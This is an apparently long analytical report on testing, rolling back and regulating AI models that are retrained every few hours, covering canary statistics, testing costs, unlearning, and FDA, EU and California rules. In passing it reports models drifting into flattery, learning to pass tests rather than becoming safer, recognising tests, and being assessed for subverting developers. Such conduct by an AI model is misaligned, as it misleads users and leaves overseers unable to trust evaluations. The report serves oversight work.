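Qin and colleagues measured how well gating and rollback each deal with bad updates. They trained robot skills in a simulator, using four runs of 13 rounds with a different random seed for each run. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights, for twelve bad updates in total.

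The gate tested the candidate and the current version on 30 new episodes each, and rejected the candidate if its average reward was more than 10% lower. It rejected all twelve damaged versions, and the robot's performance did not drop. The rollback rule released every version and restored the previous one if reward during deployment fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It reversed all three bad updates in three of the four runs and none in the fourth.

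In the fourth run, the bad updates lowered reward by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the rule's 15% limit. A 10% limit would have caught only the third. That fall would have measured 19.2%, over the 15% limit, if the baseline had been the mean of the last three rounds instead of the median. When the researchers later added weaker noise to the final versions, the rule missed every fall smaller than its limit, including one that averaged 12.7%.

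The gate's perfect score is not very impressive, because the damage in its tests was large. It lowered reward by 16.0% to 36.4%, well above the 10% limit, so the gate was almost certain to detect it. The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the undamaged candidates across four runs, with none rejected in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Nobody knows how many of the rejected undamaged candidates were real improvements. At the average rate, the gate would reject about one undamaged candidate a day for a developer with 4.8 candidates a day.

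The benefit of testing first should carry over to language models. The gate stopped the damaged versions before they went into service, whereas under the rollback rule reward fell by an average of 17.6% when a damaged version arrived. Any rollback rule with a fixed limit will probably miss a steady run of smaller losses.

The kind of damage carries over much less well. With neither safeguard, about one more round of training repaired the damage in 11 of the 12 cases. Training removes random noise because noise lowers the reward, but it would strengthen an update that makes the model flatter people, because flattery raises the reward. Neither rule would have caught such an update, since both measured only reward.

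### A fault with 14 descendants

If a developer updates a model every five hours and discovers a serious fault three days after the update that caused it, about 14 newer versions will already build on that update (72 ÷ 5 = 14.4).

The developer first has to find the bad update. If every checkpoint is stored, they can test the middle one for the fault, discard the half that cannot contain the cause, and repeat. Four tests are enough to search 15 versions. This works if the fault appeared in one step. A habit that grew over many updates has no single cause, so the developer has to pick the last version in which it was still acceptable.

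The simplest response is to revert all 15 versions to the parent of the bad update. This certainly removes the fault from the weights, and the parent's earlier test results still apply. The developer loses three days of learning, which may matter little if each update brought only a tiny gain. If a flaw in the reward caused the fault, the developer has to correct it before training resumes, or the model will learn the same fault again.

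The developer can try to save those three days of learning by starting from the same parent, removing the tainted batch and repeating the later updates. But versions that already had the fault produced the answers in all 14 later batches. If the fault was flattery, these batches contain flattering answers that users rewarded, so the developer has to filter every batch for flattery.

The replayed model also differs from the models that wrote the data, so the batches are no longer on-policy. The developer can correct for this by giving each answer the weight

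w = (probability under the replayed model) ÷ (probability under the model that wrote it).

The more the two models differ, the more the weight concentrates on a few answers. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the useful share of the data is about e^(−2D), where D is the KL divergence per answer. That share is 96% at 0.02 nats, about 14% at 1 nat and about 2% at 2 nats. Replay is therefore reasonable after small updates but wastes most of the data after large ones.

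Even a careful replay produces a new model rather than the old one without its fault. When Schröder retrained four adapters on the same data with a different random seed, average accuracy stayed about the same, but each original and its retrained version gave different results on 90 to 144 of the 2,340 test items. The replayed model therefore has to go through the whole gate.

Schröder's training method makes tainted data easier to remove. Each release is a fresh adapter trained from the original model on all the data so far, so the developer can delete the bad records and retrain once. This was practical with 2,100 records, but it would take far more compute for a product that collects billions of tokens in each cycle. The developer would also still need to filter out records that a faulty version helped to produce.

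The third choice, fixing forward, means keeping the current version and training the fault out of it. Cursor did this when it began to penalise Composer's broken tool calls. If this works, the model keeps everything useful it has learned, but users stay exposed to the fault until the repaired version ships, and the repair can cause new faults. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly trains small production models. When it added 17 examples to fix two remaining failures, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it restored the previous version instead of adding more data to compensate. On a spam-detection task, successive repairs made the model alternate between missing spam and flagging genuine messages.

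| Response | When users are protected | What the developer loses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert all 15 versions | As soon as the servers switch | Three days of learning | The old version has gone stale |
| Replay without tainted data | After retraining and a full test | Computing time and part of the data | Later batches bring the fault back |
| Fix forward | After the next successful update | Little, if the repair works | The fault persists or a new one appears |

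For a serious fault, the safest course is to return users to the clean parent at once, then treat any replayed or repaired model as an ordinary candidate. The developer can abandon the replay if three days of learning do not justify the computing time. For a mild fault with a clear cause, fixing forward is usually enough.

### Removing the lesson from the weights

Machine unlearning is a possible fourth response. It tries to remove the influence of particular training data by editing the finished weights, ideally leaving a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. The developer cannot check this directly without training a model that never saw the data, and unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Schröder found that two models trained on identical data differ on about one test item in twenty, so even with a retrained model for comparison, a small remaining influence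 would be hard to tell from that variation.

Unlearning also works better on facts than on habits. A developer can list the conversations that contain a person's address and test whether the model still repeats it. A habit of overstating certainty is harder to trace and test for, because it could show up in any answer and may have been learned from thousands of ordinary conversations. An edit may also suppress the habit without removing it. Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment can return with further training. Their finding did not involve unlearning, but it raises the concern that an unlearned habit could also return when the model is trained again every five hours.

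*In-Cell Learning* (2026) makes an update removable from the start by storing it as a separate increment to the original weights. Discarding the increment restores those weights bit for bit, and the paper gives a bad training batch as one reason to do so. Its research version took twice as long as the base model to answer, and its tests on the largest models were single runs. The method also would not fully solve the problem of the 14 descendants, because those later updates learned from conversations that the bad update had shaped, and discarding its increment does not remove what they learned.

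### What stays after a rollback

Lonkar points out that a rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere. An agent may have sent emails, moved money or merged faulty code. Some actions can be compensated for, such as with a refund or a second change that removes the code, but an email can only be followed by a correction. The developer needs to decide before release which actions are irreversible, and require a person's approval or a short delay before an agent takes them. If the logs record which model version took each action, the developer can also find the affected customers and tell them.

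User memories can carry a fault back into the restored version. Suppose a version that flattered users recorded that someone's business plan was excellent. The restored version will read that note and may repeat the praise. If each note is labelled with the version that wrote it, the developer can set aside everything the faulty version wrote. Deleting all those notes would also remove true facts, such as a user's allergy, so a better remedy is to have the restored version write new notes from what users said.

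A rollback also needs to cover conversations waiting in the training queue. With a five-hour update cycle, a developer who switches the serving version but forgets the queue could train the fault into the next update that day. The safest order is to stop training, switch versions, and then remove the bad version's conversations from the queue. Those conversations may also have entered test sets built from live requests and affected any reward model trained on users' ratings. If the developer restores the language model but keeps that reward model, the fault may soon return.

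Other models may have learned from the bad version's answers. Jiang and colleagues describe updates passing from general models to industry models, then to models for single applications, and sometimes to other model families through synthetic training data. OpenAI's goblins reached GPT-5.5 in a similar way. Within one company, a lineage record can identify the affected models, and the company must then decide whether to revert, replay or repair each one. For models at other companies, the developer can only publish the fault and its dates so that those companies can check their own data, though any that trained on the answers without permission may never check.

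The effects on users are the hardest to undo. Some users will have made decisions on bad advice, stopped checking the model's work or rewritten their instructions to suit the faulty version. No technical fix can reverse this, so the developer has to tell them what was wrong, when it happened and which answers to check. General release notes are probably not enough for a fault that affected a few people badly, because those people may not realize the notes apply to them. If the developer can identify them from the logs, it should contact them directly.

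## Can checking keep pace with frequent updates?

A rollback can't undo everything a bad update did, so the developer needs to find faults before later updates build on them. With a new candidate every five hours, it has little time to do that. Offline suites can finish within the cycle, as Cursor's do. Live tests can't finish until enough users have passed through them, and expert testing depends on when people are available.

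### How long a canary takes

Suppose a product handles 10 million interactions a day. The developer sends 1% of them to the candidate and another 1% to a control arm on the incumbent, so each arm collects 100,000 interactions a day. If the incumbent fails at rate p₁ and the candidate at rate p₂, each arm needs about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

interactions. The two z values set the error rates. For a 5% chance of stopping a harmless candidate (a one-sided test) and an 80% chance of catching a bad one, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.18. For a rise in failures from 10% to 11%, the formula gives

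n = 6.18 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.01² ≈ 11,600,

which takes just under three hours to collect. Smaller rises take far longer because the difference is squared.

| Rise in failures | Interactions per arm | Time in a 1% canary | New candidates in that time | Time after correcting for 15 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 11,600 | 3 hours | 0 | 5.7 hours |
| 1% to 1.1% | 128,500 | 31 hours | 6 | 63 hours |
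| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 1.85 million | 18.5 days | 89 | 38 days |

The last column splits the 5% false-alarm rate evenly across 15 updates, about three days' worth. This correction raises z_α to 2.71 and roughly doubles the number of samples needed.

Only the check for a rise from 10% to 11% fits in a five-hour cycle, and it no longer fits after the correction. A developer who stops every canary after five hours will have about 20,800 interactions per arm. That is enough to catch a rise from 1% to about 1.26%, but the canary would miss a rise from 1% to 1.1% about three times in four.

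Real canaries are usually slower than this. The formula treats every interaction as independent, but failures cluster within users. If each user makes 50 requests and the correlation between one user's results is 0.05, the sample has to be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, and the three-hour check takes about ten hours. The formula also assumes that the developer can recognise every failure. With an 80% chance of catching a bad update, one in five gets through, and raising that chance to 95% takes 1.75 times as much data. Sequential tests shorten the wait when a fault is large, but they do little to speed up confirming that a small fault is absent.

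### Faults too rare for a canary

For the worst faults, the developer hopes to see no cases at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean interactions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean interactions, the developer can be 95% confident that

p < 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the developer needs 3 million interactions without a fault to show that it occurs less than once in a million. The 1% canary takes 30 days to collect that many interactions, and in that time the trainer produces 144 new candidates. If the fault occurs once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

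Someone also has to review those interactions, since failures that no one reports would otherwise be counted as successes. At one minute each, 3 million reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's work. An AI reviewer is much faster, but if it misses 20% of failures, the developer needs 3.75 million interactions instead of 3 million. If it also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people still have to read about 3,000 answers for every 3 million interactions.

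Developers can check for rare failures with far fewer tests if they choose the prompts. Suppose one interaction in 10,000 contains a dangerous request of some kind, and the candidate complies with 1% of those, so it fails once in a million interactions. Testing 300 dangerous prompts without a failure then provides as much evidence as testing 3 million random interactions without one. This depends on the developer knowing which requests are dangerous, and on the prompts resembling what users really write. Checking for equally rare faults that nobody foresaw still takes 3 million random interactions.

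### What safety testing costs

Automated safety tests are fairly cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that help with everyday tasks, uses about 1,000 runs per model, averaging 20 turns each. It estimates fees of $50 to $500 per model, although its token counts and listed prices imply about $1,050 for the most expensive model. Even at that price, testing a new candidate every five hours would cost less than $2 million a year.

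Capability tests for agents cost more. The median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks is roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). At Cursor's pace, that would come to about $1.4 million a year. One attempt per task is often too few. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in all eight. Eight runs per task would bring the yearly cost to about $11 million.

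These are list prices, and a developer running its own model pays less. A large company could probably afford them, but a start-up probably couldn't. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance has fallen dramatically, so developers can't count on testing getting cheaper. Researchers have noted that evaluating checkpoints on the scale of the Pythia project, which released 154 for each of 16 models, may even cost more than pretraining the models did (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*).

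With enough machines, a developer can run a thousand tasks at once, but the suite still takes as long as its longest task. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each machine-learning competition, PaperBench gives it 12 hours to reproduce a research paper, and RE-Bench allows up to eight hours per research task. These suites measure whether a model can do AI research, an ability that safety testers watch closely, and none of them can run at full length within a five-hour cycle.

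Human experts take longer still. miclchen collected published testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model, and warns readers to check the original sources. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

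| Outside test | Time | Five-hour cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | 14 |
| SecureBio (biological risks), GPT-5.5 | 8 days | 38 |
| METR (autonomous abilities), GPT-5 | 3 weeks | 101 |
| Period the EU's code of practice calls appropriate for most serious risks | at least 20 business days | 134 |

The three weeks for GPT-5 seem to be near the upper end. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous period of outside access is between two and three weeks. Conditions also seem to be getting worse. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

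Two companies have begun to embed outside testers, which should save the time that outsiders spend getting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and Apollo will place six people in the company for four months.

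A five-hour cycle would produce about 580 checkpoints in four months, so no such team could study each one. But some of the claims Apollo will assess concern how models are trained and monitored, such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Findings about these claims might hold for many checkpoints, as long as the training method and monitoring stay the same.

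### Bigger canaries and cheaper tests

If the canary and the control arm each take half the traffic, the 31-hour check takes 37 minutes, and the 18.5-day check still takes nine hours. A small fault reaches about the same number of people before the test detects it, whatever the canary's size, because the test needs the same number of interactions. A larger canary is more dangerous when a fault is severe. If engineers need ten minutes to react, a 1% canary serves about 700 bad answers, and a 50% canary serves about 35,000. That is a good reason to start at 1% and expand within the hour if nothing alarming happens.

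Enlarging only the control arm doesn't expose more users to the update, since the control arm gets the incumbent model. If the other 99% of traffic serves as the control, the check takes about 16 hours instead of 31. The developer then has to measure failures across all traffic, which is easy if the measure is clicks but expensive if answers have to be graded.

Automated auditors save human time instead. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of Petri, a tool that can put a model through thousands of scenarios. But automated auditors are less original than human testers, and using the same one on every candidate leaves the same blind spots each time. Models also increasingly recognise tests, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

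Live learning could make checking even harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that a model that learns from being tested may learn to pass tests instead of becoming safer. With pooled updates, the developer can keep test conversations out of the training data. That isn't possible when a model changes its weights during every conversation, unless the developer tests a copy and then discards it.

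The same article suggests checking the model's internals after each batch. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check that all 50 were still there, which would take much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. The article acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

A developer can also run less of each suite. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once its confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three agent benchmarks, this took substantially fewer steps and preserved the ranking of agents. Another method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, which cuts the evaluation required by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ordinary question sets can be cut by a factor of 100 to 200.

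These shortcuts suit leaderboards better than release gates. Agents on a leaderboard often differ by many points, but a candidate and its incumbent may differ by less than one, and a small prediction error could hide the difference. Dropping the easy tasks removes those the incumbent nearly always solves, where a new failure would be most worrying. If the developer stops a run early, nobody sees whether the agent would have deleted the files at the end.

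### Testing several updates together

Instead of testing 15 updates one by one, a developer can compare the version after all 15 with the version before them. If each update has a 2% chance of containing a fault, this combined test fails 26% of the time. After a failure, four more tests find the faulty update by repeatedly halving the set of updates, so the developer runs about two tests on average instead of 15.

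Bundling also makes small losses easier to detect. If each update raises the failure rate by 0.01 points from a base of 1%, detecting the effect of a single update takes about 12.3 million interactions per arm, or four months in the 1% canary. Together, the 15 updates raise the rate to 1.15%, which takes about 14 hours to detect in the same canary. Testing updates together can also reveal effects that appear only in combination. For example, OpenAI made changes to GPT-4o that were harmless separately but together made it flatter people.

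The main drawback of bundling is that good and bad updates wait together, and a gain from one update can hide a loss from another. If each update had a 10% chance of a fault, 79% of bundles would fail. A bundle with several faults needs several searches, and four 31-hour tests in a row take more than five days.

Bundling also suits live learning poorly, because the trainer needs data from each new version. The developer could release the 15 updates after short individual checks and test the bundle afterwards, but users would encounter any faults the short checks missed before that test. If the developer held all the updates back until the bundle was tested, the trainer would go without that data.

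### A fast lane and a slow lane

Another arrangement sorts updates by how far they move the model's behaviour from a reference version. Updates within a set cap go through automated tests and a short canary release, while larger changes wait for a full review. Outside testers and red teams (people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave) examine a new reference version every few weeks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar rule for regulators, with limits on drift from the evaluated model and automatic re-evaluation when a model exceeds them.

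This is probably the most practical of the options, but the slow lane limits it more than it first seems. If a full review takes three weeks and the next one starts when it ends, the newest reviewed version is always between three and six weeks old. The live model has to stay close to that version for up to about 200 updates. If the developer measures the cap from a version still under review, the cap guarantees nothing until the review ends. And if the review finds a fault, about 100 newer versions may have inherited it.

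The developer also gives up protection against rare, severe behaviour between reviews, because a cap loose enough to allow useful learning only weakly limits rare behaviours. So every candidate should be tested on the short list of dangerous prompts, even in the fast lane. Updates that teach the model something new may be the most valuable kind, but they will usually end up in the slow lane.

### Training often and releasing seldom

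A developer can train and release on separate schedules, such as training every few hours and releasing once a week. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts a similar arrangement for the most capable systems. Companies would keep a continually learning model mostly in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can evaluate them thoroughly.

A week in the 1% canary gives 700,000 interactions per arm, enough to detect a rise in failures from 1% to about 1.04%. It would detect a rise from one failure in 100,000 interactions to nearly three, but would not reliably detect a doubling. Weekly release also leaves time for day-long agent tasks and several days of human testing.

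Weekly releases hinder learning, because between releases the trainer gets data from an increasingly outdated version of the model. A developer could offer the frequently updated model to volunteers, perhaps 5% of users, and give everyone else the weekly release. The volunteers would supply fresh data, but only a twentieth as much as all users would.

For most products, the lost speed would probably matter less than it seems, given how modest Cursor's published gains were.

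### Models that learn for one user or one firm

All of these methods assume that many users share one model. But Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a scenario in which companies pay for checkpoints trained continually on their code, documents and internal messages. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a law firm's model that learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes.

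At a firm whose 500 employees each make 40 requests a day, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 11% takes 28 hours, even if half of all requests go to the new weights. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes 13 days. For one person making 100 requests a day, the same checks take 232 days and seven years, respectively. An update for one person also has no canary cohort, because it affects nobody else.

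The developer can still test each model offline, but the cost grows with the number of models and updates. Updating 100,000 personal models daily and running a $50 safety suite on each would cost $5 million a day. Testing is more realistic for firms. Running an $800 capability suite and a $500 safety suite on a weekly update would cost about $68,000 a year. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts the cost of one senior engineer above $200,000, so a large firm might well pay for the tests. Separate weights also make serving more expensive, because servers now save money by processing many users' requests together through the same weights.

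A canary can still test the training procedure. The developer turns on learning for a random 1% of customers, keeps the rest on fixed weights, and compares how the two groups of models turn out. Each model now counts as one observation. If 3,000 models learned for a month and none went wrong, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the procedure ruins fewer than one in a thousand models a month. With a million customers, that could still mean up to a thousand bad models every month.

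Regression tests can also miss dangerous new abilities. Mint's column argues that a law firm's model could become exceptionally good at finding loopholes that criminals could use. Its scores on legal tasks would rise, so a gate that checks only for drops in performance would pass it. For individually trained models, the gate needs an upper limit on dangerous abilities as well as a lower limit on useful ones.

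### Testing the path instead of each step

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to re-evaluate a general-purpose system after every learning step if it learns separately for each user, because there are too many tasks and copies to test. They accept that full tests after each step are possible in traditional online learning, where a system learns well-defined tasks in sequence. They propose testing trajectories, the ways a system's behaviour can develop as it learns.

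Checking begins before release in a sandbox, a controlled environment where copies of the system learn over many sessions. Evaluators write some of the inputs, including hostile ones, and simulated users supply others. The evaluators periodically pause the learning to measure what each copy can do and how it tends to behave. After enough runs, they can estimate how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how easily an attacker could cause it.

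The runs also provide training data for a second tool, the predictive monitor. This model forecasts a system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs, with a stated uncertainty. After release, the developer could pause learning or intervene when the forecast looks bad or is too uncertain, without running a full test suite on every copy.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles. Learning may be chaotic, so that tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially. If a difference doubled every ten updates, it would be a thousand times larger after 100 updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace, which is too far ahead for any monitor to forecast. Learning may also have several possible end points, which the paper calls attractors. A model that became slightly flattering by chance might draw users who reward flattery and stay that way, while all the sandbox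 copies settled into a plainer style. Attackers make both problems worse. No number of normal runs can prove that a system has neither problem, though one example is enough to prove that it has one.

Part of their answer is to build systems that are easier to predict. They suggest contractive updates, which bring two slightly different copies closer together when both learn from the same experience. They also suggest gates on what the system may learn, and circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning. They acknowledge that how often real systems are chaotic or have several attractors is still an open empirical question.

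The cost per copy depends on how many copies the results cover. Suppose evaluators run 300 trajectories of 100 updates each and spend $800 on tests at every tenth update. The tests alone cost $2.4 million, more than a year of running the same suite on every Cursor checkpoint. For one pooled model, testing each update directly is cheaper and more reliable. For 100,000 personal models, $2.4 million would pay for only about half a day of testing with the $50 suite.

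Evidence from real sequences of updates is only starting to appear. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, scores successive weight updates against the checkpoint the sequence started from and counts the cases that got worse. It also reports the worst stage, so a bad period in the middle is visible even if the final score is good. The benchmark repeats training with another random seed to separate the effect of update order from chance, which the three earlier driving benchmarks in its comparison don't do. A developer that has kept its checkpoints could analyse its own updates in the same way with little extra work.

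### Is it feasible?

Much of the disagreement about feasibility arises because people mean different things by "checking." Jackson and colleagues run every Composer checkpoint through evaluation suites before release, so regression testing can evidently keep up with a five-hour cycle for one shared model with a fairly narrow job. They don't claim to repeat a full safety review each time, and by the arithmetic above no canary could find rare faults that fast. Pacchiardi and colleagues mean thorough evaluation of general systems that may exist in thousands of versions, so both positions can be right.

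Checking throughout learning was recommended before chatbots were trained live. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends it, especially for safety-critical uses, despite the extra computing time, because undesirable behaviour can develop unnoticed between infrequent tests. *Position* (2026) argues for continual learning wherever a deployed system receives ongoing feedback, and says evaluation has to continue alongside it. It also recommends treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which seems unwise for a product that may need a rollback.

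*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is more cautious. It expresses hope that AI companies will not publicly release agents whose updates are unbounded, meaning that the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that was extensively tested. It describes such releases as somewhat unlikely, particularly if systems that store their lessons as readable text turn out to be good enough for most office work.

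Their definition may already cover Composer, because Cursor has published no limit on how far a checkpoint may drift from an earlier, fully tested one. But users only receive fixed snapshots that have passed some tests, so Composer also resembles the arrangement these authors would accept. Which description fits better depends on how thorough Cursor's test suites are, and the company has not published their full contents.

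Other writers expect commercial pressure to determine whether models keep learning after deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the pressure towards continual learning "immense", since users want models that adapt and businesses want models that improve from feedback, but it thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most advanced models. Mint calls it "only a matter of time" before AI labs ship models that keep learning, and suspects that only safety worries are holding them back. Even the more cautious writers expect open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once the technique is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, companies that had held back would have a strong reason to follow.

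Leading companies' behaviour in late 2026 gives mixed evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security. So a company under heavy competition can choose to slow down. But its chief executive had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the rule covers the use of new models in AI development, not how often a product's weights may change. A developer like Cursor, which competes on how well its model suits its users this week, has stronger commercial reasons to keep the cycle short.

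## What laws, regulators and company policies require when a model changes

Competition gives developers a reason to keep their update cycles short, so it matters whether anyone else can require a check. Several sets of rules already cover products that change after release, but they differ in which changes require a new check and who decides that such a change has happened.

### Change plans for medical devices

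For years the FDA approved only locked algorithms, and a manufacturer needed a separate review before each update. Feng and colleagues give the example of ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Training on more scans might have improved it, but the review requirement would have discouraged its maker from doing so.

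The FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Afterwards the manufacturer can make any change that the plan covers without a new submission. The agency explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. Both versions divide the plan into three parts:

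1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often it will make them, and whether software or a person will apply them.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

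The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. A plan for ContaCT could cover retraining on more scans from the same kinds of patient, support for a new make of scanner, or perhaps a simple extra input such as the patient's age, but it could not change the device's intended use.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a change plan with a hypothetical program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a stated non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that passes this test. In a second scenario, retraining leaves the sensitivity and false-alarm rate unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission before offering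 this feature, because the plan contains no tests for it.

The FDA guidance also recommends testing each modified version against both the original device and the last modified version, so that small losses do not add up unnoticed. The agency asks how the manufacturer will keep the test data reliable despite repeated use, and whether it has criteria for rolling an update back. If a change fails its tests for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer has to record the failure and not implement the change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or a court injunction. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer decides on each update itself, but it cannot loosen the plan's rules on its own.

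Another rule keeps a slightly worse update of one product from becoming the standard for the next. A US manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as the FDA cleared it, without any changes made under the plan.

An early device to use such a plan was Caption Guidance, which coaches medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020.

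The guidance allows updates at any frequency, from once a year to continuous, and the FDA will consider plans in which software applies them automatically, preferably within stated limits. In practice, the number of patients limits update frequency more than the guidance does. Suppose 5% of intensive-care patients become unstable, and the old and new models disagree on 5% of those. By the formula used earlier for test suites, showing that sensitivity has fallen by less than two percentage points takes about 770 unstable patients, or about 15,400 intensive-care patients in total. A large hospital group might see that many in a few months, but no hospital could in five hours.

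### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For many of these systems, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself.

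A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

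A hiring tool might retrain every week on which applicants employers chose. If the provider documented the weekly retraining and its limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants, an update within those limits needs no new assessment. An update outside them probably does, because the provider did not plan for it and it may affect compliance.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its own future inputs. The hiring tool could easily create one, because employers interview the people it recommends and the next batch of training data then contains no evidence about the people it rejected. Providers have to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain.

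The EU's exception resembles the FDA's change plan, but when a provider assesses its own system, no outside body approves the list of planned changes before release. The provider has an incentive to write the list broadly. Coding assistants and chatbots are not high-risk by default, so these articles would not normally apply to a product like Composer. The duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages, starting later than those for general-purpose models.

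### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A developer that releases 1,750 live updates a year therefore creates no new models. No single update starts a new procedure, but the developer can't avoid its duties by splitting a large change into small ones.

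The strictest duties apply to developers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce risks continuously. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. It doesn't specify how long the intervals should be or whether releasing a five-hour checkpoint is a key decision.

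The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and before releasing a deliberate change that undermines their earlier reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. At Cursor's pace, a developer could ship about 880 checkpoints between two six-monthly reports, unless it concluded that one of them had undermined those reasons.

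A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its duties then cover only the modification. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that this threshold does not apply to the original developer.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so Cursor would count as a modifier of another company's model. If each live update used 0.01% of Kimi K2.5's training compute, no single update would come near one-third of that compute, but the combined total would pass one-third after about 3,300 updates, or just under two years. The outcome therefore depends on whether updates count separately or together.

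### California's rules for substantially modified models

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so live learning counts towards it. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and each update adds 10²², it reaches the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months at about five updates a day, and the update that crosses the threshold may be no different from the one before it.

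A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a report. The law itself does not define the term. The developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The state can therefore hold a developer to the criteria it wrote, though vague criteria would be hard to enforce.

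SB 53's definition of deployment also affects canaries, because it excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer could argue that a canary is an evaluation. That argument looks weak when the users in the cohort are doing their own work and don't know that they have the candidate, but the definition doesn't settle the question.

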